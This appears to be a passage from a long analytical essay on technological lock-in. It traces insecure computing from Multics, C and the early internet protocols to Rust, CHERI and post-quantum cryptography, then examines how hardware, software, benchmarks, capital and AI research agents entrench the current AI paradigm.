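Capability systems, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed in 1966, more directly address the problem of a game that can read its user's private letters. A program starts with no permissions and receives an unforgeable token, or capability, for each resource it needs. A text editor would get a token for the one file its user has opened. Researchers built several such systems, but none became a mass-market standard.

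Bell Labs withdrew from Multics in 1969 because it was expensive and late. By 1973 the protected core of Multics took up 628 kilobytes, about fifty times as much as the first PDP-11 version of Unix. Makers of small computers also assumed that a single-user machine needed little protection. The Air Force supported work on the security kernel but ended it in August 1976, although Karger and Schell say it was succeeding and cost little by military standards. They had an interest in the project, but engineers did later build kernels of this kind for the VAX minicomputer and ordinary PC processors. By 2002 vendors were saying that the market would not pay for high security, while customers complained that no mainstream product offered it.

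### Protocols without proof of the sender

Three internet protocols of the 1980s originally did not require proof that the information sent through them was genuine. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass this information on. Another network could therefore announce a bank's addresses and receive its traffic. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into a number that computers can use, so a forged reply could send customers to a fake site. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) carries email and lets the sending computer state who the message is from, so anyone could write to customers in the bank's name.

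David Clark, one of the internet's chief designers, set out its priorities in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The overriding aim was to connect existing networks. Seven other goals followed in order of importance. The first was to keep working when parts of the network failed, and the last was to track who used its resources. In comments added in 2013, Clark observed that the list did not mention security and that the paper did not hint that failures might be malicious. His list of goals for a new internet, drawn up in about 2008, put security first.

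The designers' top goal was for the network to survive failures, so they kept information about each conversation in the computers at either end, and almost none in the machines between them. This made the network robust, but it relied on trusting those computers, with few ways to restrain one that misbehaved. The designers accepted the risk because the first experiments involved only a few kinds of host software, which they could control.

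The main safer option was public-key cryptography, published in 1976, which lets anyone check a signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* reports that Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's core protocols, said stopping to add it would have delayed a project already five years old. It also reports that in 1978 the US National Security Agency resisted encryption of the protocols. Even with encryption, networks could not have checked route announcements without a trusted record of who owned which addresses.

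The protocols spread because they required so little of the networks they joined. A network only had to carry a packet of perhaps 100 bytes with reasonable reliability, so connecting a new network was usually simple.

### Worse is better, and somebody else's loss

Richard Gabriel, a designer of the language Common Lisp, explained the success of Unix and C in *The Rise of Worse is Better*. He contrasted designers who insist on "the right thing" with those who put a simple implementation first. Unix and C ran well even on the slower or smaller half of computers. A system that offers 50 to 80% of what people want can therefore spread everywhere while its rival is still unfinished. Its users learn to expect less, and enough experts then work on it to make it nearly as good as the rival. Gabriel says that by 1987 Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but far more people wanted to improve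 C.

Gabriel's main example is a Unix operation that could fail halfway and return an error code, leaving each program to try again. The rebuttal *Worse is Worse*, hosted on Gabriel's own website, calls this stupid because every such request then needs its own retry code. The same objection applies to C's lack of automatic bounds checks, which saved its designers work in one compiler but has left millions of programmers to write the checks by hand ever since.

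Gabriel's account explains why people adopted a simple design, but not why sellers neglected security once they could afford it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson traced this neglect to incentives. Network effects, high switching costs and the low cost of making another copy tend to give software markets a single winner, so it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform also has to attract developers, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson thought this was why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why most programs on the better-protected Windows NT ran with administrator privileges.

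Buyers could not correct the problem because they could not tell secure software from insecure. Anderson compares this to a used-car market with equal numbers of good cars worth $3,000 and bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price drops to $1,000. Much of the loss from insecure computers also falls on people other than their owners. A computer owner might pay $100 for protection against attack, but not $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon. The owner of a safer design is therefore unlikely to earn the profit that Liebowitz and Margolis expected.

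Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. Liability therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount spent, although the countries' banks may have differed in other ways. Anderson's argument applies better to Windows than to early Unix or the internet, whose designers were researchers who were not competing for a market.

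### An open choice or a changed setting

On one reading, the industry passed over a viable, safer rival. Multics was running before C existed, Hoare's customers had used bounds checks since the 1960s, and the 1974 report described the danger in detail. The report reached the makers of Unix. It suggested that a compiler could secretly insert trap doors into the programs it translated, and Thompson built such a compiler for an early version of Unix.

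On the other reading, the designers chose sensibly for a small community of colleagues, and the setting changed when hostile strangers came online. Ritchie wrote in 1977 that the Unix group had not faced malicious users. Doug McIlroy wrote in *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014) that few people at the time realised an attacker could turn an ordinary bug into a security hole. Ritchie once fed a huge line of text to nearly every standard Unix program, and nobody was surprised when many of them crashed. Clark recalled that the internet's designers knew of untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them" (quoted in *Internet of Crime?*, 2015). David Crocker, another early network engineer, goes further, calling it silly to think anyone could have solved decades ago problems that remain unsolved today (quoted in CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity*). His point is fair for security as a whole, but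 not for bounds checks, which Hoare's company was already selling in 1963.

The second reading fits the protocols best, because no complete and affordable alternative was ready. The evidence on operating systems is mixed. Multics was a real rival, but it was expensive and its own evaluators broke into it. The Air Force cancelled the stronger version before anyone could test it, much as Germany never built the small helium-cooled reactor.

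Each reading fits C at a different time. Leaving out the checks was reasonable on a machine with 24 kilobytes of memory, but much less so in the 1980s, when programmers brought the language to larger computers and networks. This resembles Arthur's run of adopters who want one thing, followed by others who want something else, and it does not depend on chance. The choice was probably most open from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, after memory became less scarce and before most programmers had committed to C. Experts had published warnings by then, but the Internet Worm, the first attack to make the danger widely known, did not come until 1988.

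## Measurements of the cost and pace of repairing insecure computing

By the late 2010s, software companies had begun to count the flaws that came from C and its successor C++, which kept much of C's unchecked access to memory. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company catalogued each year to memory-safety errors, despite the training, code reviews and analysis tools it gave its developers. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found the same share among 912 serious bugs since 2015. According to Chromium's *Memory safety*, half of those memory errors were "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Bounds checks alone would not prevent these bugs.

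These shares count discovered flaws without weighting them by the damage they caused. Google (2024) argues that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to exploit remotely. If so, 70% understates their share of the harm.

### Android's new code

Around 2019 Google began moving new work on Android, its phone operating system, to memory-safe languages. For low-level code it chose Rust, which Mozilla developed. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after it has been released. It also inserts bounds checks where it cannot rule out an overrun. Most of this work happens before the program runs, so Rust is nearly as fast as C.

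Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number fell from 223 (The Hacker News, 2025) to 36, which Google projected from the 27 found by September 2024. These figures imply that other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 to about 114. Rust therefore did not make Android safer in every respect, but the smaller share of memory errors reflects an 84% drop in their number, not just a rise in other flaws. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory errors' share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

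Vander Stoep also compared the vulnerability rates of the two kinds of code. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. This rate is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. The comparison favors Rust because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google later found 50 such flaws in the same Rust code, the rate would still be about a hundredth of that for C and C++.

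The guarantee does not fully cover the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code that sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers may do things the compiler cannot check. Rust's standard libraries also contain such blocks. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes how a Microsoft team used an AI system to find memory errors in these libraries. Ordinary Rust code that followed all the rules could trigger some of these errors.

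Rust also saved Google's developers time. Reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have picked Rust for work that suited it, so the language may not explain the whole difference. The company that switches gets these savings, whereas much of the benefit of better security goes to other people.

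### Why most of the old code could stay

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages, and Google had no plan to rewrite it all. Its reasoning was that flaws in old code gradually disappear as people find and fix them. If they remove a constant fraction of the remaining flaws in each period, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−t/λ)

Here λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With λ at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, half the flaws are gone after 1.7 years, and five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

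Suppose developers add 400 memory errors a year in new C code. If errors last 2.5 years on average, developers fix the remaining ones at a rate of 40% a year, and the total settles at 1,000, where additions and repairs balance. If all new code were memory-safe from then on, the total would fall to 135 after five years and 18 after ten, even if nobody rewrote the old code in a safe language. If only half of the new code were safe, about 570 errors would remain after five years, and the total would eventually level off at 500.

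By the same arithmetic, writing a million new lines in Rust instead of C prevents about seven times as many flaws as rewriting a million lines of five-year-old C would remove. In Google's simulation, the codebase doubles every six years and the move to safe languages takes ten years. Vulnerabilities still fall, even while the amount of unsafe code grows.

Independent measurements support the general shape of this decay, but its speed varies between projects. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes from 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. Lifetimes averaged about four years and roughly followed the exponential curve that Google assumes. The average was about two years in Chromium but seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. On an exponential curve with a seven-year average, nearly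 half the flaws would remain after five years and 24% after ten.

A weakness of the argument is that nobody can measure the lifetime of a flaw that nobody has found. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the rate of discovery may not fall over time, or may fall only because people search less. Other records point both ways:

- Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, found that both programs became less vulnerable with age, over 22 and nine years respectively.
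- *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities in collections of open-source packages had grown from 1,056 to 1,956 days.

A rising average does not refute the decay argument, because it could mean that people are finally finding the oldest flaws. It does show that flaws can go unnoticed in old code for a long time. Android's record fits the argument well, although Google was also strengthening its old code during those years and thinks this may have helped.

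### Patches, replacements and new hardware

Before Rust was available, engineers mostly tried to make C's errors harder to exploit. A stack canary is a secret number placed between a buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, and the program stops when it detects the change. Address randomisation moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know which return address to write. A sandbox runs risky code, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages, with so few permissions that a successful attack gains little.

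Each of these defences spread easily because it left the faulty design in place, so programmers could keep their existing code. But attackers found ways round them, for example by first tricking a program into revealing a memory address. The defences also keep using resources. Chromium isolates websites by running them in separate processes, and on phones each extra process takes memory from other apps, so the system shuts those apps down more often. Developers sometimes could not release a feature because containing it would have taken too many resources. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) warned that sandboxing and related defences "are reaching their limits". Fuzzing, which is automated testing with random inputs, was another main defence, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that its introduction did not significantly shorten the lives of memory errors.

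To protect route announcements in BGP, the internet's routing protocol, address registries began in about 2011 to let address holders publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses. The records give protection only when other networks check them and reject announcements that contradict them. By May 2024, signed records covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. These checks catch most accidents, but an attacker can still pretend to be a stop on the way to the rightful network, because the records cover only a route's origin.

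IPv6 replaces the internet's older addressing system, whose 4.3 billion addresses were too few. Engineers published it in 1995, and by 2025 nearly half of Google's users had it. It shows how slowly a shared protocol changes, though it was not mainly a security repair. IPv6 machines cannot communicate directly with machines that only use the old protocol, so early adopters had to run both and gained little. Operators also found ways to share one old address among many users, which made the switch much less urgent.

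CHERI, a project that SRI International and the University of Cambridge began in 2010, builds the repair into the processor. It revives the capability systems of the 1960s by attaching bounds and permissions to every pointer (a value that holds a memory address). The processor checks these whenever a program uses the pointer, and it does not let the program forge them. Most existing C code needs only slight changes. In a 2021 trial, engineers changed 0.026% of about 6 million lines of desktop software, or roughly 1,600 lines. But the software is safer only on a new chip that supports CHERI, and a chip maker has little reason to add the feature before customers ask for it.

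| Repair | Start | Coverage | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries, address randomisation | 1998, 2001 | Standard in the main operating systems | Software makers, and users through slower programs |
| Browser sandbox (Chrome) | 2008 | All major browsers | Browser makers, and users through extra memory |
| Rust in Android | About 2019 | Slightly more new code than C++ in 2025; most old code unchanged | Google |
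| Signed route origins for BGP | About 2011 | Over half of older-type routes by 2024 | Address registries and network operators |
| IPv6 | 1995 | Nearly half of Google's users by 2025 | Network operators and equipment makers |
| CHERI | 2010 | Prototypes and specialist chips | US and British governments, Arm and other firms |

The coverage figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the repairs by success, but they suggest that the need to coordinate matters more than technical difficulty. Google did not have to wait for any other company before adopting Rust, and it could do so one component at a time because Rust and C++ code can run in the same program. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards making the two languages work together more easily.

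### Pressure from governments

Governments have mostly relied on advice. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, called for memory-safe software in December 2023 and issued further guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2025. CISA and the FBI also asked software makers to voluntarily publish plans for their existing unsafe products by the start of 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the two agencies had found that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages. Many such projects depend on volunteers, who cannot pay for a rewrite.

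In 2024 the US defence research agency, DARPA, announced TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme to lower the cost of rewriting C code by automating translation to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer. Mechanical translation is fairly easy if it keeps C's unchecked pointers inside unsafe blocks, but this brings little benefit. It is harder to work out what the original programmer knew but never wrote down, such as how long a buffer is and which routine must release it.

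### AI as translator and attacker

AI systems can now do much of the work of rewriting insecure code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using one to help rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Engineers checked the result by differential fuzzing, which feeds the old and new versions the same generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight.

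*Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a post on the technology blog Botmonster Tech, reports that AI agents took 11 days to convert a larger project, the JavaScript runner Bun, from the language Zig to Rust. They converted 535,000 lines, or nearly 50,000 a day. The post concludes that one person with AI agents can now convert a big project if it has good tests. Much old C code lacks such tests, and the cost of checking a translation of that code has fallen less than the cost of producing it.

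Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, now uses Rust versions of basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files. These tools have had 44 security advisories, none for memory errors. A rewrite can remove one class of flaw but introduce others, because the old tools had been corrected over decades. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is also paying for a doctoral project on translating its security tools automatically (Daws, 2026, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*). Linux, Windows, Android and the version-control program Git are keeping their C code and adding Rust around it.

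Proofs could give stronger assurance than tests. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as specified. The work took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should make such projects take far less labor, and might have made a proof of the 54,000-line core of Multics realistic. People would still have to specify correctly what "secure" means, and most deployed software has no such specification.

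So far, the most visible effect of AI on deployed systems has been a rush of patches. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. Organisations then hurried to install the fixes, and some systems failed. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed PHP patching for an outage on an internal NSA network on 17 November. The report also covers outages at Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase that month, but the companies and the government found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

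Google reported that criminals were also using language models to study security patches, work out which flaw each patch fixes, and attack machines that had not installed it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

The decay formula shows why patches could arrive in a rush. If the average flaw survives for 2.5 years, people find about 330 of every 1,000 existing flaws within a year. If AI cut the average to six months, they would find about 865. Software would eventually be much safer, provided that defenders found the flaws first and could install the fixes in time. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) shows how large a single monthly batch can be, though a large batch may reflect better searching, worse code or both.

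AI has therefore cut switching costs sharply for self-contained, well-tested programs, but it has mainly sped up attacks and patching for the large systems that most people depend on. AI also weakens Google's case for leaving old code alone, which depended on flaws in that code being scarce and rewrites being expensive. Attackers can now find the remaining flaws more easily, and a rewrite costs less, so some old code that was sensible to keep in 2024 may be worth replacing in 2026.

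### Replacing cryptography before it fails

Unlike the repairs above, which began only after the damage was obvious, the move to post-quantum cryptography is an attempt to act earlier. Much of today's encryption relies on RSA or elliptic curves, methods based on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before anyone had built such a machine.

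Waiting is risky because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A US executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to finish the change (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The most important systems must adopt the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Although the threat is known and an official replacement exists, the plan allows 19 years from the first call for proposals to the final deadline.

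That may be too slow. On 2 December 2026, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the change immediately. It told them to remove several common methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda infers from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many websites, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The inference is reasonable, but the agencies have not confirmed it.

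The replacement could also prove weaker than expected. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main new standards. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the research, said it remained confident in its standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Valsorda advises everyone else to make sure they can update their systems, which applies whichever method turns out to be weak, because a system that can change its cryptography easily is not locked in to any one method.

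### How much of the delay was avoidable

Memory errors fell below a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities 37 years after the Internet Worm, but about six years after Google began to write new code in memory-safe languages. Part of the delay before then was hard to avoid, because system programmers needed a safe language with C's speed and control, and Rust had no stable version until 2015. Mozilla paid for much of Rust's early development while the larger companies were still spending heavily on finding and containing errors in C.

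The total cost of the flaw is unknown. It includes damage from attacks, decades of patching, slower programs and the replacement itself, and users bore much of it without knowing. Android's record shows that developers can repair even a deeply embedded design without discarding everything built on it. The repair was quick because one company controlled the code, could mix old and new parts, and saved its own developers time. Early adopters of IPv6 had none of these advantages, and after 30 years about half of Google's users still lacked it.

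## What makes an AI paradigm more attractive as it spreads

A developer who leaves the leading AI paradigm may have to give up many advantages at once, including fast chips, tuned software, experienced staff, willing investors and years of safety research, whereas Google could replace C in Android piece by piece. These advantages grow as more people build large neural networks, so each is a possible source of increasing returns.

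Some of the gain from wider adoption goes to a chip maker such as Nvidia, or to a single AI company such as OpenAI, rather than to the paradigm. If a company loses its customers to a competitor that builds the same kind of model, the paradigm is no weaker. Paradigm lock-in depends on how much developers would lose by changing the paradigm while keeping the same suppliers and customers.

### Chips that suit neural networks

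*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title as a term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but deep networks did not win wide acceptance until the 2010s.

The delay was largely due to the chips. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, works through instructions more or less in sequence and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A graphics processing unit (GPU), developed for video games and animation, performs many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with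 two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks were at a disadvantage in the 1980s, when most specialised AI computers ran logic programs, which suited the symbolic approach that then dominated the field. Chips designed for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Gamers eventually paid for the early development of GPUs, much as the US Navy did for light-water reactors.

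Hooker thinks newer chips make it harder to try unusual ideas. Developing a chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and it made commercial sense only if the chip's intended use would last more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimised for networks that already had paying users. Hooker cites a 2019 study in which capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

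*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) adds the example of spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed these networks since the 1990s, and they could use much less energy, but few people adopted them, largely because standard hardware runs them poorly. Hardware does not explain every neglected idea, however. Fishman and Hancox-Li also describe a change that would make artificial neurons more like biological ones, which researchers mostly ignored even though it would often take a single line of code.

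The transformer suits GPUs especially well because it can process all the words of a training passage at once, whereas the recurrent networks it replaced had to read them in order. Some engineers now design chips specifically for transformers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists several such research projects, including one that skips unimportant calculations inside the transformer's layers. *Focus Session* (2026) describes another, SwiftTron, which runs the entire transformer in whole-number arithmetic to simplify the hardware.

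*Focus Session* also reports that most existing AI chips are designed for older image networks and general matrix arithmetic, with little built-in support for operations specific to transformers. The present hardware advantage therefore extends to any design that relies on multiplying large matrices, including diffusion models and most world models. It gives deep learning more of an advantage over very different approaches, such as spiking networks, than it gives the transformer over its closest rivals.

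### Software for one chip or one architecture

Several layers of software sit between the chip and the researcher. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its own GPUs. Frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX let researchers describe a network without writing instructions for a particular chip. Kernels are small programs that carry out one operation, such as attention, as fast as the chip allows. Serving systems run a finished model for many users at once.

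Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well the three frameworks work on different chips. They sampled between 63 and 65 functions from each framework, including both popular and rarely used ones, and ran each function's own tests on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. The following shares failed some or all of their tests:

| Framework | Failures on the GPU | Failures on the TPU |
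|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function took about 6,000 times as long. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, although one would expect programmers to fix the popular ones first.

These measurements used frameworks and chips that are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date, but they are still the clearest evidence that software can tie researchers to a chip maker. They do not show a tie to a paradigm, because GPUs and TPUs both run transformers, and a state-space model written in PyTorch could face the same trouble on a TPU. JAX, which was designed with TPUs in mind, shows that a framework can work on both chips. AMD, Intel and Amazon also make chips that compete with Nvidia's, but *AI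 Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the software gap and the slow movement of data to and from memory as the two main constraints on these chips.

Kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's operations on a GPU, are closely tied to the model's architecture. Attention computes a score for every pair of words, so a passage of 10,000 words needs 100 million scores. A kernel called FlashAttention computes them in small blocks and never stores the full table, which makes attention much faster. But its programmers tuned it by hand for a few popular forms of attention. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng et al., 2024) calls the result a "software lottery", because a researcher with a new form of attention has to test it with slow code that uses too much memory.

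Dong and colleagues built a tool to reduce this problem. The researcher writes a few lines of code to change the scores or ignore certain pairs, and the tool inserts them into a fast, handwritten template. On conventional forms of attention, the resulting code ran at between 0.68 and 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention's second version. At worst it was about a third slower, which is a small drawback when testing an idea.

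Tools like this one still handle some forms of attention poorly. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) explains that they treat each pair of words separately, so they repeatedly fetch the same data when the score depends on the distance between words. More importantly, these tools make it easier to vary the transformer but do little for a model without attention. The same is true of PagedAttention, a popular way for serving systems to manage the memory that attention needs.

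### Counting only what rivals cannot use

Arthur's model shows why it matters whether rivals can use an improvement. In the even contest described earlier, each adoption adds 0.1 to a design's payoff, and a lead of 20 adoptions locks in the market.

Now suppose that each adoption pays for software worth 0.1, and that a share of this gain also goes to the rival design:

| Share of the gain that the rival also gets | Lead needed for lock-in | Average number of adoptions before lock-in |
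|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 |
| Half | 40 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 200 | 40,000 |
| All | No lead is enough | Lock-in never happens |

If A and B both run on Nvidia chips, most improvements to CUDA belong near the bottom of this table, because they may entrench Nvidia without favoring either paradigm. Attention kernels belong near the top if B has no attention layers, and near the middle if B is a hybrid that keeps some of them.

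### Skills, benchmarks and peer review

Researchers learn from experience which network designs are likely to work and how to fix training runs that fail. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that people who stop working on neural networks lose these intuitions, so they have fewer ideas and more trouble carrying them out. Researchers can take this knowledge to a new employer, so unlike CUDA, it is not tied to one supplier and mostly strengthens the paradigm.

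Shared skills also have benefits. Because transformers are now used for text, images and speech, specialists in one of these fields can read papers from the others and borrow their techniques. A rival that worked only for images would have to be good enough to make up for losing this exchange between fields.

Symbolic AI had similar advantages in skills and software, but it still lost to neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited symbolic AI but were awkward for neural networks. Many neural network researchers had to work in lower-level languages such as C++. Better tools arrived gradually, with a neural network toolbox for Matlab in the early 1990s and Torch, an ancestor of PyTorch, in 2002. Skills and software probably delayed neural networks, but they could not keep symbolic AI dominant once neural networks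 worked much better.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, also tend to favour the leading paradigm. Researchers can publish a new method more easily if it beats the best existing score. They have less reason to put effort into the older methods they compare it with, so part of the improvement in score may come from better tuning and more computing. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite a review of metric learning, in which networks learn to judge how similar two things are. The reviewers found very little progress in over a decade after they allowed for increased computing.

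Fishman and Hancox-Li's other example compares transformers with ResNets, an older type of image network. Transformers had overtaken ResNets, but some of their success came from design improvements that work in many kinds of network. When researchers added some of these improvements to ResNets, the ResNets became competitive again on large collections of images. Comparing the published scores without this test would have given the transformer too much credit.

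Peer review and funding add to the effect. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026), a paper on science in general, points out that reviewers have usually trained in the established approach, and that grant agencies want preliminary results, which are easier to get with established methods. This is a serious obstacle for a design that needs years of work before it can compete, like the slow starter in Arthur's example, but a much smaller one for a design that is already better. Deep networks themselves gained acceptance partly by performing best on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs.

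Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that "the dice are loaded" against other paradigms. They have good evidence that the contest is unequal, but they do not claim to know that a better paradigm lost. They think the only way to find out is to invest similar time and energy in the alternatives.

### Capital, customers and data

Investors have a particular reason to favour the leading paradigm, because developers can partly forecast what more money will buy. Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, to predict how far errors will fall with more computing, more data and larger models. Suppose errors fall by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing. A developer can check this with three small runs that use a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the planned computing, then extend the curve to predict the full run's errors. The three tests together would use about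 1.1% of the computing needed for the full run.

Such forecasts become more valuable as training gets more expensive. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), the expert assessment cited earlier, reports that the cost of training leading models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. That implies a little over $400 million for a leading model in 2026. An investor can back twenty small projects in the hope that one succeeds, but backing twenty rivals at $400 million each would cost $8 billion.

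Developers of a rival paradigm can plot their own scaling curve, however, from three test runs that would cost less than $5 million in total, at 1.1% of $400 million. The results might understate the paradigm's potential, because nobody would yet have tuned chips and software for it, but they would give investors something to judge. Scaling laws also predict errors, not revenue, so even the leading paradigm's investors are guessing about revenue, which matters most to them. The rise in training costs is well documented, but nobody has measured how much of the investment is due to predictability and how much to the products that already sell.

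Revenue and data from customers mostly favour individual companies rather than the paradigm they use. A company with many users can spend their payments on its next model and learn from how they use the current one. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* explains that the logs AI agents leave while writing software can be used to improve later agents. But a company that switched paradigms would keep its customers and could still use much of its data. Conversation records would help train any system that works with language, although they would help less with a world model that has to learn from video and physical actions.

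### AI systems that help build AI

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

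OpenAI updated its estimates in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the increase may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they assigned.

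OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on these agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

This feedback clearly helps companies that have good agents. It would also entrench the paradigm if agents were better at extending their own kind of system than at developing a different one. There are some reasons to expect this. Agents learn from existing code and papers, most of which concern current methods. OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to advance "deep learning and alignment", so it is directing its agents towards the paradigm it already uses.

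Agents' uneven success rates may also favor established architectures. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. A new architecture needs a lot of new code for running and serving it. But OpenAI did not compare agents' work on different paradigms, so this evidence is only suggestive.

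Mabrok argues more broadly that if scientists use AI mainly to work faster within existing theories, those theories become more productive, and setting them aside means giving up more progress. This would apply to AI paradigms if agents sped up work on the leading paradigm more than work on its rivals. Suppose a rival needs 100 researcher-years of development, and the same effort would otherwise yield 100 units of progress in the leading paradigm. If agents triple the speed of work on the leader but do nothing for the rival, developing the rival means giving up 300 units. If they triple the speed of both, the rival needs only a third of the time, and the loss is 100 units again. If they triple the leader's speed and double the rival's, the loss is 150 units.

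Mabrok also gives several reasons why AI might help researchers escape lock-in. Its training data includes abandoned ideas and records of failure, and it can search these for a forgotten method that suits a current problem. It also has no career to protect, though a model trained on researchers' writing may absorb their opinions about which ideas are promising, and people still choose most of its tasks. But agents do make it easier to try neglected ideas. *CuBridge* (2026), for example, uses language models to adapt expert-written attention kernels to new forms of attention.

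### Safety knowledge that does not carry over

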